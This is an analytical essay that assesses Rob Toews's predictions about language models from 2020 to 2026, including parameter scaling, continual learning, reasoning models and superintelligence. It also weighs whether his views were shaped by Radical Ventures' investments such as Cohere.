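Their success does not show that size alone was enough. Parameter counts did not keep climbing as Branwen had first expected, and by 2022 he was predicting a halt, because new research indicated that the largest models had been trained too little for their size. Developers also added methods that GPT-3 lacked, such as training on human feedback, and built reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Nobody knows how a plain text predictor with the computing budget of 2026 would perform, so nostalgebraist's forecast, if he meant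 it only for larger versions of GPT-3, has not been cleanly tested. Branwen's forecast was broader, because he counted on better methods as well as bigger models. He had called GPT-3's design obsolete and its training about as crude as possible.

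## What Toews wrote about language models afterwards

In December 2020, within months of calling GPT-3 overhyped, Toews published ten AI predictions for the coming year, the first of an annual series. One was that somebody would build a language model with more than a trillion parameters, about six times as many as GPT-3. He thought it would "most likely" come from OpenAI and be called GPT-4, according to the reprint in Consulting Point's *10 AI Predictions for 2021*.

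Toews was right about the model's size but wrong about who would build it. *Trillions of Parameters* recounts that Google introduced Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion parameters, at the start of 2021, and that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence followed with WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion. Radical Ventures later listed the forecast among his "significant wins", and it did anticipate where the industry was heading. BigDATAwire's *10 NLP Predictions for 2022* (2022) described the period as an arms race, in which Microsoft and Nvidia had also built a model with 530 billion parameters. But a parameter count doesn't measure ability, and Switch Transformer uses only a small part of its parameters on each token, so its total is not directly comparable with GPT-3's. The forecast also doesn't show whether Toews expected a larger model to understand more.

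### What was still missing in 2021

Toews gave his view of language models' understanding in a June 2021 Forbes column. He named four things AI could not do: use common sense, learn continuously, understand cause and effect, and reason ethically. SwissCognitive's *What AI Still Can't Do* (2021) reproduces the column's opening, and cur.at has a longer text.

To illustrate common sense, Toews described a man who goes to a restaurant, orders a steak and leaves a big tip. People know that he ate the steak, although the story never mentions it. Toews argued that they know this because they carry lasting mental representations of things and how they behave, and that deep neural networks "do not form such mental models". He wrote this a year after the GPT-3 column, so he may not have made the same argument there.

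His evidence was thin. He cited GPT-3's wrong answer to Kevin Lacker's question about whether a toaster or a pencil is heavier, and explained the mistake by saying that the internet evidently contains little discussion of what the two weigh. More training text might fill that gap. Being unable to form mental models at all would be a deeper problem, and one wrong answer cannot show which of the two problems GPT-3 had.

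Toews also quoted Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the language model startup Cohere and a co-inventor of the transformer. Gomez conceded that these models did worse than people at common sense, and expected the first solution to come from systems that were "in some way hybrid".

Toews wrote that a program with the right data would detect that roosters crow at sunrise but could not establish which event causes the other. This is true of a program whose only data are the times of the two events. A language model is also trained on what people have written about roosters, including causal explanations, so the example fits GPT-3 less well than machine learning in general.

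Toews did not think these weaknesses counted against the field. He told readers to treat them as "an inventory of the challenges" for researchers.

### The language columns of 2022

Toews joined Radical Ventures in September 2021, three months after that column appeared. The firm was a founding investor in Cohere, which sells access to its own language models, so it had a direct financial interest in the technology. According to the editor's note on Toews's *Language Is The Next Great Frontier In AI*, Radical's managing partner, Jordan Jacobs, discussed the idea for Cohere with its founders and encouraged them to start the company. Radical invested as soon as they incorporated.

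That December Toews predicted that language AI would "take center stage" in 2022, with more startups getting funding in language than in any other category of AI. He also predicted that Cohere, last valued at $200 million, would be worth more than $1 billion within the year. When Radical Ventures published excerpts from his predictions, it disclosed its investment in ClimateAi beside a forecast about climate companies, but included no such note beside the forecast about Cohere. Toews also predicted that Toronto, Radical's home city, would become the world's most important AI hub outside Silicon Valley and China. Radical had invested in two of the four startups he cited for this, Cohere and the self-driving company Waabi.

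A year later, Radical Ventures' *10 AI predictions for 2023* (2022) counted "the dominance of language AI" as a hit. Toews's actual prediction was narrower. He had compared how many startups would get funding, and Radical gave no count. The broader version did come true, helped by the release of ChatGPT a month before the year ended. Radical did not list his forecast of a model with more than 10 trillion parameters among the hits. Toews had also mentioned in passing that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had done "intriguing recent work" on the power of smaller models, which turned out to be a better guide than the parameter forecast.

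The two language columns appeared in the first half of 2022. In the first, Toews wrote that the technology was at "a critical inflection point", about to move from research into widespread use. He said that AI could "correctly answer complex medical queries" and explain the biology behind the answers. Robert Dale had objected to a similar claim about GPT-3. Radical ran the excerpt, with a Cohere image at the top, in the week that Cohere announced $125 million in new funding. Radical, an investor in Cohere, chose the passages and had little reason to include any that expressed doubt.

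The second column, *A Wave Of Billion-Dollar Language AI Startups Is Coming*, predicted that language AI would generate "many billions of dollars of value". It went through startups by category and featured three that Radical had backed: Cohere; BirchAI, which served healthcare call centres; and Twelve Labs, which built search for the contents of videos. Radical's introduction to the excerpt identified all three as its portfolio companies. Toews led the investment in Twelve Labs, according to his Radical Ventures biography.

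He was right about the money, though much of it went to other companies and other products. He described Cohere as increasingly focused on models that analyse text instead of writing it, for uses such as search and content moderation, but the product that took off that November was a chatbot that writes. According to his later *5 More AI Predictions For The Year 2030*, the annualised revenue of Anthropic, a Cohere competitor, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion within months, mostly because of demand for AI that writes code.

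### GPT-4 and the first reasoning model

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Toews predicted that OpenAI would release GPT-4 within a couple of months and that "yes, it will be a big deal". OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. In *How Accurate Were Our 2023 AI Predictions?*, Toews (2023) marked the forecast correct. He was right about its ability, as GPT-4 was the model that answered all 15 of the old trick prompts. He had also written that the excitement over ChatGPT would be "a mere prelude" to the reaction to GPT-4. His review did not revisit that claim, which is doubtful because ChatGPT was what made language models famous.

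In the next item on the same list, Toews warned that developers would start to run out of text to train language models on, because the world's supply is finite and the amount used for training was growing fast. Andy Jones had been less worried about this in 2020. A year after making the forecast, Toews marked it correct too, because "we are much closer to running out". By that standard, it would have been correct in any year when developers used more text than before. Researchers were concerned about a shortage, but Toews's grade doesn't show that one had begun.

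His view of reasoning changed more clearly at the end of 2024, after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. In *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?*, Toews wrote that o1 had opened "an entirely new vista" for research. He took his explanation from an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that two general methods keep improving as computing power grows: learning and search, which means trying out possibilities. Earlier language models had relied heavily on learning during training. Toews argued that o1 added large-scale search while answering, so that using more computing power on a question could produce a better answer. He thought people did not yet appreciate how much this mattered, whereas in 2020 he had called GPT-3 overhyped.

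The mathematical results of 2026 bear out his enthusiasm for reasoning models. In a column excerpted in Radical Ventures' *Will Reinforcement Learning Take Us To AGI?*, he also argued for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. He found it compelling because it is "not bound by human competence or imagination", whereas a model trained on examples labelled by people can learn only what the labels contain.

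Toews continued to object to hype about AI products. In his forecasts for 2025, as excerpted by Radical Ventures, he predicted that the payments company Klarna's claims about its use of AI would "prove to be wildly overstated". He expected every organisation to gain from AI eventually, but wrote that many problems remained before AI agents could completely replace human workers, and that inflated claims did the field a disservice.

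### Learning after training

Toews's longest-held doubt was about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new experience after training ends. He devoted a March 2025 column to it, *The Gaping Hole In Today’s AI Capabilities*.

Toews distinguished between training, when a model learns from a large body of data, and inference, when people use it. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing from the new facts and situations that come up in daily use. To give it new knowledge, developers typically have to train it again from scratch, which can take months and cost tens of millions of dollars for the most powerful models. People, by contrast, learn while they work. Toews concluded that until researchers close this gap, "true human-level AI will remain elusive".

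The description of the two phases is accurate, but the claim about retraining is too strong. Developers can continue training an existing model on new material. This costs much less than starting again, but the new material may overwrite what the model learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Toews had named it in 2021 as the main obstacle.

A model can also use new information without learning it. GPT-3 did so with the invented words in its prompt, and a company can put this morning's documents into the prompt of a current model. The model loses the information once it leaves the prompt, unless other software stores it and supplies it again. How much this matters depends on the job. Like a person who keeps good notes but forgets each working day, such a model can do a lot but will not become more skilled with practice.

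The conclusion also depends on what "human-level" means. If it includes getting better at a job by doing it, the conclusion follows almost by definition. If it means only doing the work as well as a person does, the argument also needs a reason why fixed parameters prevent this, and the excerpt gives none. Models have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

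Toews had made nearly the same argument in the 2021 column, where he imagined a robot on a distant planet that must adapt to conditions nobody trained it for. He was more hopeful then, writing that continual learning had begun to reach commercial use. His example was Lilt, a translation company whose model trained on each correction from a human reviewer as it came in. Four years later he wrote that the general ability "has long remained out of reach". In December 2025, in *10 AI Predictions For 2026*, he still counted its absence among the "fundamental shortcomings" of AI systems, though it had become a fashionable area of research. Radical's excerpts from his 2026 columns contain no later assessment.

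### Superintelligence and the columns of 2026

In the same list, Toews predicted that in 2026 people would talk much less about superintelligence and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. He saw a consensus forming that superintelligence was probably not close, and that it might not matter much because existing AI could already create trillions of dollars of value. He had never liked the concept of AGI, and in *5 AI Predictions For The Year 2030* (2024) he called it "not particularly coherent", since AI would far surpass people in some ways and still lag behind them in others.

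The forecast looks wrong. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The administration applies the term to all AI, so the order shows that the word has spread more than that the idea has. The idea is in fashion too, though. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The fairest test of Toews's prediction would be to count how often company leaders use each term, but nobody seems to have done this. The first forecast on his list, that Anthropic would go public in 2026, was correct. The company did so on 19 November, in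 what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever.

In *To Build Stronger AI, We Need To Better Understand The Human Brain*, Toews (2026) described a race for human-level AI that no company had yet won, and called the current approach "evidently imperfect". Four technology companies would spend more than $600 billion on AI infrastructure that year, he wrote, while one of the best-funded brain research programmes in history has $600 million for ten years. The companies were spending about ten thousand times as much per year. He thought some of that money would do more for AI if it went into studying the brain.

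His other complaint in 2026 was about waste. In an interview on *Predicting AI*, a podcast from the investment firm Hg, he called it "just astonishing how powerful these models have gotten", but predicted that the way people built AI in 2026 would look "egregiously resource intensive" in hindsight. He said a large data centre can draw two gigawatts, twice as much as San Francisco, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. This comparison makes AI look more wasteful than it is, because one data centre can serve many people at once, and two gigawatts would power 100 million brains. He made the point better in the column on 2030, where he predicted that the energy needed for each task would fall a great deal, even if AI's total consumption did not.

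### His own marks

Each December Toews grades the previous year's ten predictions. He gave himself eight out of ten for 2023, six for 2024 and five for 2025. He told Hg that he tries to be "a somewhat hard grader". For example, he had predicted that robotaxis would win at least a tenth of the ride-hailing market in five American cities, and he marked the forecast wrong when they did so in three and came close in two others.

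The scores are weak evidence about his judgement of language models, because most of the predictions concern other things, such as chips, robots or politics. He attaches no probabilities to them, so a safe forecast counts as much as a risky one. The decline from eight to five means little, since someone who is right about six times in ten will often score anywhere in that range with only ten forecasts a year. Some of the wording is also loose enough to allow generous marking. Toews marked as correct his prediction that an alternative to the transformer would win "meaningful adoption" in 2024, while noting that the transformer remained dominant "by far".

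He also used companies Radical had invested in as evidence for his forecasts. He cited the revenue growth of Hebbia, in which he had led Radical's investment, to show that language models had transformed search in 2023. He cited work by Nabla Bio, another Radical company, to support his forecast about scaling in biology.

The grades for 2025 also contain a discrepancy. The ninth prediction in Radical's original excerpts is about Klarna, but *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (Toews, 2025) lists one about robotaxis as the ninth and does not mention Klarna. The switch did not raise Toews's score, because he marked the robotaxi forecast wrong, but it left the Klarna forecast, his only one about exaggerated claims, ungraded.

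### Evidence or interest

Toews's later writing is more favourable to language models than his verdict on GPT-3, for two plausible reasons. The evidence may have changed his mind, because GPT-4 and the reasoning models could do things that GPT-3 could not, which gave him good reason to reconsider his complaint that GPT-3 lacked reasoning. His position at Radical, which invests in AI companies, may also have influenced him. However, he was forecasting larger models and calling AI "capable of wonders" before he joined the firm, and his later judgements do not always favour its investments. In the Hg interview he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the only true frontier laboratories in the West, leaving out Cohere, one of Radical's investments.

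The other possibility is that his position influenced his view. His emphasis changed most between June 2021 and early 2022, when he moved to Radical, well before GPT-4. The main visible advance in that period was that the models got larger. In June he had quoted Cohere's chief executive on what language models could not do, and by the next spring he was presenting the company as a leader of a coming boom. Radical still listed Cohere among its companies in 2026. *Radical Ventures launches Canada’s largest VC fund with $1-billion USD first close* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the firm raised US$1 billion for a new fund that September.

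The sources do not show which of these explanations is right, and both may be partly true. Toews may also have joined Radical because he already believed in language AI, in which case the belief led to the financial interest. His continuing doubts are only weak evidence of independence, because a venture capitalist can profit from the weaknesses of existing AI. When he wrote that models could not keep learning, he added that startups were making exciting progress on the problem, and Radical invests in startups.
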